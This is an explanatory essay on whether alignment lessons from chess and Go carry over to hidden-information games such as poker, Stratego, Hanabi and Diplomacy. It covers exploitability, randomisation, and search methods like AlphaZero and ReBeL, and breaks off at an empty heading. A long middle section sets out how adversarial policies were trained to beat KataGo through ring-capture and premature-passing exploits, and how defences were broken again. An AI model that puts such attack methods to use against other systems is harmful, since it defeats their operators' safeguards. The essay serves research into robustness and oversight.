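# Why Alignment Lessons from Perfect-Information Games May Not Transfer to Hidden-Information Settings

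## What perfect and hidden information mean

In game theory, a game has perfect information if every player, when moving, knows everything that has happened so far. Chess and Go are the standard examples. Hidden information is anything relevant that at least one party cannot observe. Poker players hold cards that their opponents cannot see, and players of the board games Stratego and Diplomacy conceal pieces, orders or plans.

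The distinction matters to AI research because some of the field's best-known successes come from chess and Go. Programs became stronger than any human at these games by playing against themselves, with no reward except the result of the game, on a board that anyone could inspect. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, want to know how much of this carries over to systems that negotiate, write software or give advice. In such work, the AI and its overseer (the person or system that judges, rewards or approves its behaviour) often each see things that the other does not.

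### The parts of a game

A game has players, actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the player has observed. A policy that gives more than one action a nonzero probability is a mixed strategy.

In one version of matching pennies, Ann lays a coin on the table, heads or tails up, and then Bob lays down his own. Bob wins a point from Ann if the coins match and loses a point to her if they differ. The game tree starts at a single node, where Ann chooses heads or tails. Each choice leads to a separate node where Bob chooses heads or tails, so the game has four possible endings. Bob wins in two of them and Ann wins in the other two.

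If Bob can see Ann's coin, the game has perfect information, and backward induction solves it. This method starts at the ends of the tree, finds what the last player would do at each node, and works back toward the start. Bob matches the coin at each of his nodes, so Ann loses a point whatever she does.

Now suppose Ann covers her coin with her hand. The branches of the tree stay the same, but Bob can't tell his two nodes apart. They form one information set, which contains all the situations that look the same to the player who must move. Bob can no longer plan "heads here, tails there", because his policy has to use the same probabilities at both nodes. If Ann shows heads with probability $p$, Bob expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points from playing heads and $1 - 2p$ from playing tails. Neither choice earns him anything only when $p = 1/2$, and by the same reasoning Bob should also mix half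 and half. Ann now breaks even on average, which is a full point better for her than when the coin was uncovered.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against given policies of the others. If Ann shows heads 60% of the time, Bob's best response is to play heads always, for an average gain of 0.2 points a game. (How much a best-responding opponent gains beyond the equilibrium result is called a policy's exploitability.) In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing policy alone, so each policy is a best response to the rest. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, write this condition as

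$$v_i(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi_i} v_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i,$$

where $v_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $\pi^*$ the equilibrium policies of everyone, and $\pi^*_{-i}$ those of everyone except $i$. Half-and-half mixing by both Ann and Bob satisfies it.

Matching pennies is also a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Self-play trains a system for such a game by having it play against copies of itself and increasing the probability of decisions that led to wins.

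Information sets are rarely as small as Bob's. Brown and colleagues give the example of two players who each roll two dice and hide one. Each player knows three of the four dice, so six possible rolls look the same to that player. Someone who sees only the two public dice must consider 36 possible rolls.

### Imperfect and incomplete information

Imperfect information and incomplete information are different gaps in a player's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes uncertainty about the play of the game from uncertainty about its structure. Under imperfect information, a player cannot tell which moves or deals have taken place. Under incomplete information, a player does not know some part of the game itself, most often what the other players want. Uncertainty about what an opponent will do next is separate from both,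 and is common in chess.

Everyday usage blurs the distinction between imperfect and incomplete information. An article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, uses "imperfect information" for both a poker player who cannot see the other hand and a house buyer who does not know how high a rival will bid. Under the stricter usage, the house buyer has incomplete information, because the rival's limit is a fact about the rival's payoffs. Merging the two terms is reasonable, though, because in the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed that the same mathematics can handle both cases if an unknown payoff is treated as the hidden result of a chance event at the start of the game.

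The difference between seeing a player's moves and knowing the player's aims still matters for questions about AI. Someone watching a parent play chess with a child sees every move but may not know whether the parent is trying to win. Similarly, an overseer with a complete log of an AI system's actions may still be uncertain about the system's aims.

Simultaneous moves and dice are borderline cases. Simultaneous moves count as imperfect information, even if they happen at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two firms that fix their marketing plans months apart. If neither knows the other's plan when it decides, their moves are simultaneous in the relevant sense. Dice are more disputed. In backgammon nobody knows the next roll, but both players see it when it falls. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) groups backgammon with chess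 and Go because all players have identical information about the current state, but some other writers do not group them together. The distinction used below is whether one party can see something that another cannot.

### Six games on three scales

Games differ in what information is hidden from the players, how far the players' interests conflict, and whether the players can talk. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses a scale for conflict of interest that runs from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, through mixed motives to pure conflict.

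| Game | What is hidden | Interests | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Nothing | Pure conflict | None |
| Heads-up (two-player) poker | Each player's private cards | Pure conflict | None that binds; bets give evidence about cards |
| Stratego | The types of the opponent's pieces, until they fight | Pure conflict | None |
| Hanabi | Each player's own cards, which the others can see | Pure common interest | True hints only, in limited supply |
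| Diplomacy | Orders not yet revealed, private messages, intentions | Mixed | Free and private; none in the "no-press" variant |

The amount of hidden information varies enormously among hidden-information games. In Texas hold'em, the usual form of poker in AI research, each player holds two private cards, so there are 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above $10^{33}$.

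In the card game Hanabi, hidden information is the main obstacle even though all the players want the same score. They work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, in rising order, but they hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why players cannot just tell each other what they hold. A hint must point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank, and it uses up one of the team's eight information tokens. Players therefore also have to infer why a teammate gave one hint and not another.

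Diplomacy is the easiest of the six games to misdescribe, because it has hidden information even though its board is fully visible. Seven players command units on a map of Europe. Everyone can see where every unit stands and who owns each of the 34 supply centres that decide the game, and there are no dice. But a player cannot see the orders that the others are writing for the current turn, the messages they send one another, or what they intend.

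Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, use a small example to show how much depends on the orders alone. France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy. If Germany sends its unit in Munich to the same place, the two bounce and neither gets in. France can order its unit in Marseilles to support the move, which makes it two against one, but an Italian move on Marseilles cuts the support and the units bounce again. France can see all four units, but to choose well it would have to know what orders Germany and Italy have written, and perhaps what they have promised each other.

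Orders, private messages and intentions also stay hidden for different lengths of time. Players see each other's orders at the end of the turn. A third player may never see a private message. In the full game, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes it, players use these messages to form alliances, make promises and try to deceive each other. Intentions never appear on the map, so other players can only infer them.

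*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) calls Diplomacy a zero-sum game. This is true over all seven players, but when a zero-sum game has three or more players, two of them can still have shared interests. For example, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) scores a draw by giving each player the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so the scores always add up to one. Suppose that France and Germany hold 10 centres each and Italy holds 14, so that France and Germany score about 0.25 each. If each of them takes two centres from Italy, both their scores rise to about 0.37, while the total stays at one.

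### Hidden, or only hard to work out

A chess novice can see every fact about the position but still cannot judge it, because they lack the computation, or the trained judgement that stands in for it. Chess is finite under its usual drawing rules, so backward induction could in principle solve every position, but Anthony and colleagues cite a game tree size of about $10^{123}$, which is too large for anyone to work through. A poker player, by contrast, does not know which cards the opponents hold. Reasoning about the betting can show that some hands are more likely than others, but it cannot reveal the actual cards.

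A simple test separates the two: imagine showing the player everything. Whatever difficulty remains was never due to hidden information.

Much of Hanabi's difficulty remains even when nothing is hidden. In *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards*, Baffier, Chiu and colleagues (2016) studied a solitaire version in which the player sees the cards in hand and knows the exact order of the deck. They allowed any number of colours and ranks, since a fixed deck of 50 cards is a finite puzzle. Deciding whether the player can complete all the stacks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even when the player can keep only two cards in hand. Hanabi is therefore hard both because information is hidden and because planning is hard even with full information, and hints can help only with the hidden information.

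A game's size does not indicate how much information it hides. According to Moravčík and colleagues, heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is comparable in size to Go, with more than $10^{160}$ decision points to Go's roughly $10^{170}$. But poker requires a different kind of reasoning, because the right bet depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold. A player has to infer this from the opponent's betting, which itself depends on what the opponent believes about the player's cards.

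Fog of War chess is a closer comparison because it is chess with part of the board hidden from each player. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that a single information set often contains a million positions and can contain a billion. Players still need to calculate as in ordinary chess, but they must also decide when to use a move to gain information and keep track of what the opponent knows.

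An overseer may be unable to work through the information they have, or they may be missing information, and the remedies differ. A reviewer given 50,000 lines of AI-written code can see all of it but needs help reading it. If the reviewer doesn't know which files the AI consulted, they need access to that information, however capable they are.

### The argument under test

The case against carrying lessons over from chess and Go runs as follows.

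1. In chess and Go, self-play, an exact win/loss reward and checkable moves produce reliable play.
2. Each of these depends on a shared view of the state.
3. Real agents and their overseers do not share a view.
4. So the lessons may fail outside such games.

Premise 1 is true of average strength but doubtful for the worst case. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go system far stronger than any human. These programs do not play Go well, but they win by luring KataGo into blunders, and human experts can learn the method. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat each of them. Go is a perfect-information game, so these results contradict premise 1 unless "reliable" means "reliable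 against ordinary opponents".

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which looks stronger for self-play than for the other two items. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, Brown and colleagues note, every position has a single value under equilibrium play, which a program can learn and look up. With hidden cards, the visible situation alone has no such value. But a hand of poker also ends in an exact number of chips, and a dealer can reject an illegal bet without players sharing their cards. Self-play does not always need players with a shared view either. Sokota and colleagues used it to build a Stratego program that beat the most decorated human player, although their simulator had access to the true identity of every piece during training. Perhaps these methods need some party that can see everything, whether or not the players can, as in chess, poker and Stratego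 but not in a salary negotiation.

Plenty of expert opinion supports premise 3. Zhang and Sandholm write that most real-world settings are games of imperfect information, and name negotiation, business, finance and defence. Eugene Vinitsky, a co-author of the Stratego work, told MIT EECS much the same. These statements are about rivals and trading partners, but the premise also covers an AI and the person overseeing it. The information gap between them varies, since some overseers read a full log and others see only a finished answer.

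The conclusion depends on how "depends" is read. If the lessons strictly require a shared view, they fail without it, and "may" is too weak. If a shared view is only the easiest way to get a clean reward or a checkable move, other arrangements might also provide these with more effort.

Even when a lesson from chess fails to transfer, the cause may be mixed interests rather than hidden information. Suppose Ann can keep one point or hand it to Bob, in which case it grows to four and Bob either returns two or keeps them all. Both players see every move. By backward induction, Bob would keep all four, so Ann keeps her one, and both end up worse off than if Bob could have committed to sharing. In a two-player zero-sum game, they could not both lose out this way, because one player's loss is the other's gain. Unlike in other games, any equilibrium policy also guarantees its player at least the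 equilibrium result, whatever the opponent does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues that two-player zero-sum games are rare in the real world and over-represented in AI research. By its rough count, work on them received 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning papers made to multi-agent research, compared with 2% for economics papers.

The other rival explanation is limited computation, together with the behaviors that a particular training method produces. The Go results fit this explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a system that plays only equally strong opponents may never explore the unusual positions in which it makes mistakes.

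Chess and Diplomacy differ in hidden information, players' interests, number of players and communication, so comparing them cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chess and Fog of War chess differ in little except what the players can see. Poker and Hanabi both have hidden cards, but players compete in poker and cooperate in Hanabi. Comparing the full game of Diplomacy with its no-press variant isolates the effect of communication between players.

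## Exploitability and the need to randomise

The attacks on KataGo show that a program can beat ordinary opponents and still lose to one that has prepared for it. Exploitability measures how badly a program does in this worst case.

Take a two-player zero-sum game, write $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's expected payoff, and let $v^*$ be player 1's payoff in equilibrium. (Every equilibrium of such a game gives the same payoff, so $v^*$ is a single number.) The exploitability of player 1's policy is

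$$\text{expl}(\pi_1) = v^* - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The minimum is what player 1 gets once player 2 has chosen a best response. No policy can guarantee more than $v^*$, so exploitability is never negative, and only equilibrium policies bring it to zero. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version for a pair of policies, one for each seat at the table:

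$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

This is the average of the two policies' separate exploitabilities, because $v^*$ cancels out. A player using a pair with zero exploitability, and playing each seat half the time, will at least break even on average against any opponent.

### When scissors counts double

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors small enough to work out by hand. If either player chooses scissors, the winner gets 2 points from the loser instead of 1. Ann chooses first but hides her choice until Bob has made his. Bob's points are as follows.

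| | Ann plays rock | Ann plays paper | Ann plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob plays rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bob plays paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob plays scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose Ann plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Bob then expects $2s - p$ points from rock, $r - 2s$ from paper and $2p - 2r$ from scissors. The rules treat both players alike, so the equilibrium payoff is zero, and Bob cannot exploit Ann only if none of his options has a positive expected payoff. That requires $p \ge 2s$, $2s \ge r$ and $r \ge p$, so $p$, $2s$ and $r$ must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to one, Ann must play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

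If Ann always plays rock, Bob plays paper and she loses 1 point a game. Always playing paper or always playing scissors costs her 2. If she plays each a third of the time, Bob's best response is to play rock every time. He then wins 2 points from her scissors, loses 1 to her paper and ties with her rock, for an average of 1/3. Against the 40/40/20 mixture he averages zero whatever he does, so its exploitability is zero. (All three choices are also worth zero to Ann in equilibrium, which is why a program that looks one move ahead and reads off these values cannot recover the right mixture.)

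Low exploitability guards against losing but may do little to help a player win. If Bob always plays rock, Ann's equilibrium mixture only breaks even, whereas always playing paper would win her a point every game. But she would then lose 2 points a game if Bob switched to scissors.

### Why chess needs no dice

Now suppose that Ann has to show her choice before Bob makes his. She will lose at least one point whatever she plays, and rock limits the loss to exactly one, so always playing rock is now her optimal policy. It still loses 1 point a game, as it did when her choice was hidden, but its exploitability has fallen from 1 to 0, because the equilibrium payoff has dropped to −1 and exploitability includes only the losses that a better policy would have avoided.

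The same reasoning covers chess and every other finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information. Backward induction assigns a value to each position. Choosing at random between several moves yields an average of their values, which is never better than the value of the best move. A player can therefore pick one best move in each position and lose nothing by being predictable. An opponent who had read an optimal chess program's code would gain no advantage, because the value of each move is already calculated against the best reply. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) traces the perfect-information result to Ernst Zermelo in 1913. John von Neumann's more general minimax theorem, which covers hidden information by letting players randomise, followed in 1928.

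This argument fails when information is hidden. Covering her choice helps Ann only if Bob cannot work it out another way, and he can if her policy is predictable. Some learning algorithms can only produce policies that never randomise, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors every such policy is maximally exploitable.

Hidden information does not always make randomising necessary. If Ann and Bob each secretly write down 1 or 2 and the higher number wins a point, both should write 2 every time. Even in poker, near-equilibrium play can be nearly predictable at particular decisions. In the nearly optimal policy that Bowling and colleagues computed for a two-player form of the game, the dealer opens by just matching the existing bet only 0.06% of the time overall, and no more than 0.5% of the time with any one hand.

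### The policy can be public, but the draw cannot

Ann could publish her 40/40/20 policy before the game and it would cost her nothing, since the calculation above already assumed that Bob knew it. What she has to hide is the result of each random draw. If Bob could see the draws in advance, perhaps because he had worked out her random number generator, he would beat her every time. He would win 1 point when she drew rock and 2 when she drew paper or scissors, for an average of

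$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.6$$

points a game. That is worse for Ann than always playing rock. A randomised policy is only as good as the secrecy of its draws.

Keeping the policy secret does help a player whose policy is flawed. If Ann plays each option a third of the time, she loses nothing until Bob notices, but he can estimate her frequencies by playing her long enough. Security agencies face the same problem with patrols. Bowling and colleagues mention game-theoretic systems for scheduling air marshals, airport checkpoints and coast guard patrols. A smuggler who watches a harbour for months may learn how often the coast guard visits. A well-designed schedule remains effective even then, as long as the smuggler can't find out where the boats will be tomorrow.

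### Exploitability without hidden information

The formula for exploitability does not require hidden information, although poker and rock-paper-scissors can give that impression. Any policy that falls short of optimal play has positive exploitability, in Go as in poker. It was unclear how exploitable a very strong Go program would be, but there were reasons to expect its exploitability to be small. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, and that earlier researchers had argued that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

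To test this, they trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries had "gray-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its internal weights. KataGo did not change during the attack. Each adversary began with a random network, played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the researchers started each one against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

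Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against a version that played without searching ahead, by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary the win. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

A second round of training, which used about 14% of KataGo's training computation, exposed a more serious flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (roughly, positions examined) per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10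 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the games are split evenly between the colours so that perfect play by both sides averages 0, the adversary's 97.3% win rate corresponds to an exploitability of at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. The true figure could be higher, because a trained adversary need not be a best response. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack, by Timbers and others, that beat a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits.

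The adversary could query KataGo's network but KataGo could not query the adversary's, which could be seen as a form of hidden information. This would not have mattered if KataGo's policy had been optimal, and carrying out the attack did not require such access. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. KataGo lost these games because it misjudged positions in which every stone was visible.

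Most amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, much as in rock-paper-scissors. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, though, Go has some policy that escapes the cycle without randomising, even if nobody has found it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings of stones already on the board. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after the adversary was trained further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

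Tseng and colleagues tested this defence again on KataGo versions with more than twice as much of the new training. They retrained the old adversary and brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. They also found a new attack that doesn't involve rings. It leads KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, although it worked less well when KataGo searched more. Against the May 2024 version, a ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

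For the second defence, the researchers alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but not the last one, which won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repeated training had made this attack much harder to scale up.

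The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods, so they might fail to recognise a ring that spans half the board. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer-based program from scratch. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits.

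Later work has made the choice of network look more important. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, what they call the attack probability was 24% for this network and 70% for a purely convolutional one. Resistance to recorded attacks is a weak test, however, because the repaired versions of KataGo also did well against old adversaries but failed against new ones.

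In their comparison, both networks learned from a million games between strong humans, without self-play. The convolutional one was still highly vulnerable, so self-play cannot be the whole explanation. A simpler account is that large rings are rare in almost any collection of normal games, so a network trains on too few of them to learn how they work.

The KataGo project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began moving its self-play training to them in August. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. They could still be exploitable, since the versions that lost to the ring attack were also far stronger than any human.

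### Measuring exploitability in poker

Although poker has hidden cards, researchers know the exploitability of some poker programs far more precisely than that of any top Go program. This is mostly because computing exploitability exactly means finding a true best response, and Go has too many positions for that. Heads-up limit hold'em, in which two players make bets of fixed sizes, has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, few enough that shortcuts researchers had found by 2011 made the calculation feasible.

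Bowling and colleagues, who first announced their result in *Science* in 2015, used this calculation to check a program called Cepheus. Its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, they imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, without ever making a mistake against Cepheus. Luck in the cards gives each hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over the 61 million hands of this lifetime, the player would need an edge of about

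$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds a hand to show with 95% confidence that Cepheus was beatable. The program's exploitability is below this threshold, so they called the game essentially solved.

They also ran older programs against Cepheus and compared the results with each program's exploitability. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

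| Program | Loss to a best response | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, the average of the two forced bets. Polaris narrowly won a match against human professionals in 2008, yet a perfect opponent could have won nearly a third as much from it as from a player who always folds. The 2009 Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than earlier programs but was much more exploitable, because its designers had used a method that gave up any guarantee in exchange for finer detail. Ordinary matches would hardly have revealed this, because even after 100,000 hands the margin of error is larger than the gap between Cepheus and any program in the table.

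Unlike the 40/40/20 mixture in rock-paper-scissors, near-equilibrium play in poker also makes money from weak opponents. Cepheus won an average of 0.087 big blinds per hand against the best fifth of the regular visitors to its website. Poker players can make many choices that are simply bad, such as folding a strong hand, and a cautious opponent profits from these without adapting.

No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size and is far too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly. In *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) used a shortcut called local best response. The method uses a program's policy and its bets to calculate how likely each hidden hand is. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if both players only checked or called for the rest of the hand. A true best response would win at least as much, so the winnings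 are a lower bound on exploitability, just as an adversary's win rate is in Go. By this measure, leading competition programs were poor approximations of an equilibrium. Their strategies were solutions to simplified versions of poker, and the simplification led to errors in the full game.

### What hidden information adds

Most of the exploitability in these examples is ordinary error. KataGo had too few examples of rings, and the no-limit programs solved a different game from the one they played. Better training could in principle remove such errors whether or not the game has hidden information. Hidden information adds the exploitability that remains in the best policy that never randomises. This is zero in Go but 1 point a game in the rock-paper-scissors variant, where further training won't reduce it unless the system can also learn to randomise.

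Hidden information also makes some errors harder to find. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, an expert can point to the move that lost the game. But suppose Ann plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. An equilibrium player would also play each of these moves some of the time, so a reviewer who examines a single round will find no mistake. Her error is in how often she plays each move. Over 100 rounds she would play scissors about 33 times, whereas the equilibrium policy would average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Both an opponent and a reviewer with the full record could spot this difference.

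## Search and self-play between two opponents

Programs for chess and Go become strong by combining lookahead with practice against themselves. Both methods also work against an opponent with hidden cards or pieces, but only with changes.

### How AlphaZero learns chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position $s$ and returns a list $\mathbf{p}$ with a probability for each move and a number $v$ that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats four steps.

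1. From the current position, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. Where a continuation stops, $v$ stands in for the rest of the game.
2. The search produces improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it tried each move. The program uses these to choose moves for both sides.
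3. The game ends with a result $z$, which is −1, 0 or 1.
4. The program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term of the loss function brings the predicted result closer to the real one, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Since the search chooses better moves than the network alone, the network has better moves to imitate, and each improvement makes the next search more accurate. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

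The idea of scoring a position with a number instead of playing out the rest of the game is much older than neural networks. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces it to Alan Turing and Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess. It works in chess because a player who knew the exact value of each position one move ahead could play perfectly by always moving to the best one.

### Why lookahead fails when a choice is hidden

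The rock-paper-scissors variant in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double shows what goes wrong. If Ann has to show her choice before Bob makes his, her possible positions are worth −1 (rock), −2 (paper) and −2 (scissors), so one-step lookahead correctly picks rock.

If Ann hides her choice of rock, paper or scissors, all three resulting positions are worth 0 to her in equilibrium. A program that looks one step ahead and compares these values cannot distinguish the correct 40/40/20 mixture from always playing rock.

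The zeros are correct as long as Bob sticks to his equilibrium mixture. But if Ann always played rock, Bob would switch to paper. Brown, Sandholm and Amos identify the core mistake as treating the opponent's policy as fixed during search. This is harmless in chess, because the value of a position already includes the best reply to the move that led there.

Ann needs a value that depends on how often she plays each option. If she plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and Bob responds as well as he can, her expected payoff is

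$$V(r, p, s) = -\max(2s - p,\; r - 2s,\; 2p - 2r).$$

The terms in brackets are Bob's expected payoffs from his three options. $V$ is 0 at 40/40/20 and negative for every other mixture. A one-step search over mixtures therefore finds the right policy if it uses $V$ instead of three separate numbers.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos solved the problem differently. Their program lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the lookahead stops. The opponent has to make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them. If Bob can choose among always rock, always paper and always scissors, Ann's search has enough information. In poker, fewer than ten such strategies were enough for a program running on a four-core processor to beat two earlier top programs.

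### Making beliefs part of the position

ReBeL (Brown et al., 2020) builds on the idea of a value that depends on probabilities. It replaces the position with a public belief state, which combines what everyone has seen with the shared probabilities of what each player privately knows.

They explain it with a simple card game. Two players each receive one card from a 52-card deck, look at it, and take turns to fold, call or raise. Now suppose that only a referee can see the cards. On her turn, one player, Ann, announces her probabilities of folding, calling and raising for each of the 52 cards she might hold. The referee checks which card she has, draws an action using the probabilities for that card, and plays it for her.

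For example, suppose Ann announces that she will always raise with an ace and raise a quarter of the time with anything else. The referee then raises. The probability that she has an ace was 1/13 before the raise, and by Bayes' rule it is now

$$\frac{\frac{1}{13} \times 1}{\frac{1}{13} \times 1 + \frac{12}{13} \times \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Both players can do this calculation, so they always agree on the probabilities. Neither knows anything that the other does not, which makes this a perfect-information game. Unusually, though, each position includes 104 probabilities (52 for each player), and each move is a list of 156 (three for each card).

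The two versions are strategically the same if the players' policies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Bob then learns nothing new from Ann's announcement. Ann loses nothing by not seeing her card, because her plan covers every card she could have.

ReBeL trains much as AlphaZero does. From the current public belief state, it builds a tree a few moves deep and repeatedly adjusts both players' policies until they are close to an equilibrium. A neural network estimates the values where the tree stops. These values depend on the players' beliefs, which depend on the policies, so ReBeL recalculates the values after each adjustment. It uses the solution to train the network, moves to a belief state at the edge of the tree, and starts again. In a game like chess, which has no private information, this reduces to something close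 to AlphaZero.

In heads-up no-limit hold'em, ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, a top professional, and won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.069. It also came close to equilibrium in small versions of the bluffing game Liar's Dice.

### Does this remove the distinction?

If every hidden-information game has a perfect-information equivalent, then hidden information alone does not rule out AlphaZero-style training, and lessons from chess may carry over. This is a serious objection to the argument being tested, but the equivalence has two important limits.

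A method that assumes policies are common knowledge can fail against real opponents, who do not announce theirs. Suppose Bob works out that Ann should play something like 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Always playing paper is a best response to that mixture, but if Ann can predict that Bob will reason this way, she can play scissors and win 2 points every time.

Brown and colleagues solve this by having ReBeL stop its calculation at a random point and act as though everyone were using the policies it had reached by then. Bob might then play only paper on one occasion and only rock on another, but his choices average out to an equilibrium policy. They prove that, if the value network is accurate, ReBeL comes close to equilibrium play even without access to the opponent's actual policy.

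That guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Someone overseeing an AI system does not usually know its policy either, and they could not use the proof to form beliefs about what the system knows.

The other limit is size, because ReBeL's network needs an input for every private situation a player might be in. This is manageable for the 1,326 hands of Texas hold'em, but not for the $10^{33}$ or more arrangements in Stratego, where writing down a single public belief state would be impossible. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with Recon Chess, in which players share very little knowledge of the board. In games this large, the equivalence is mathematically true but does not provide a training method.

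### Why simple self-play can go in circles

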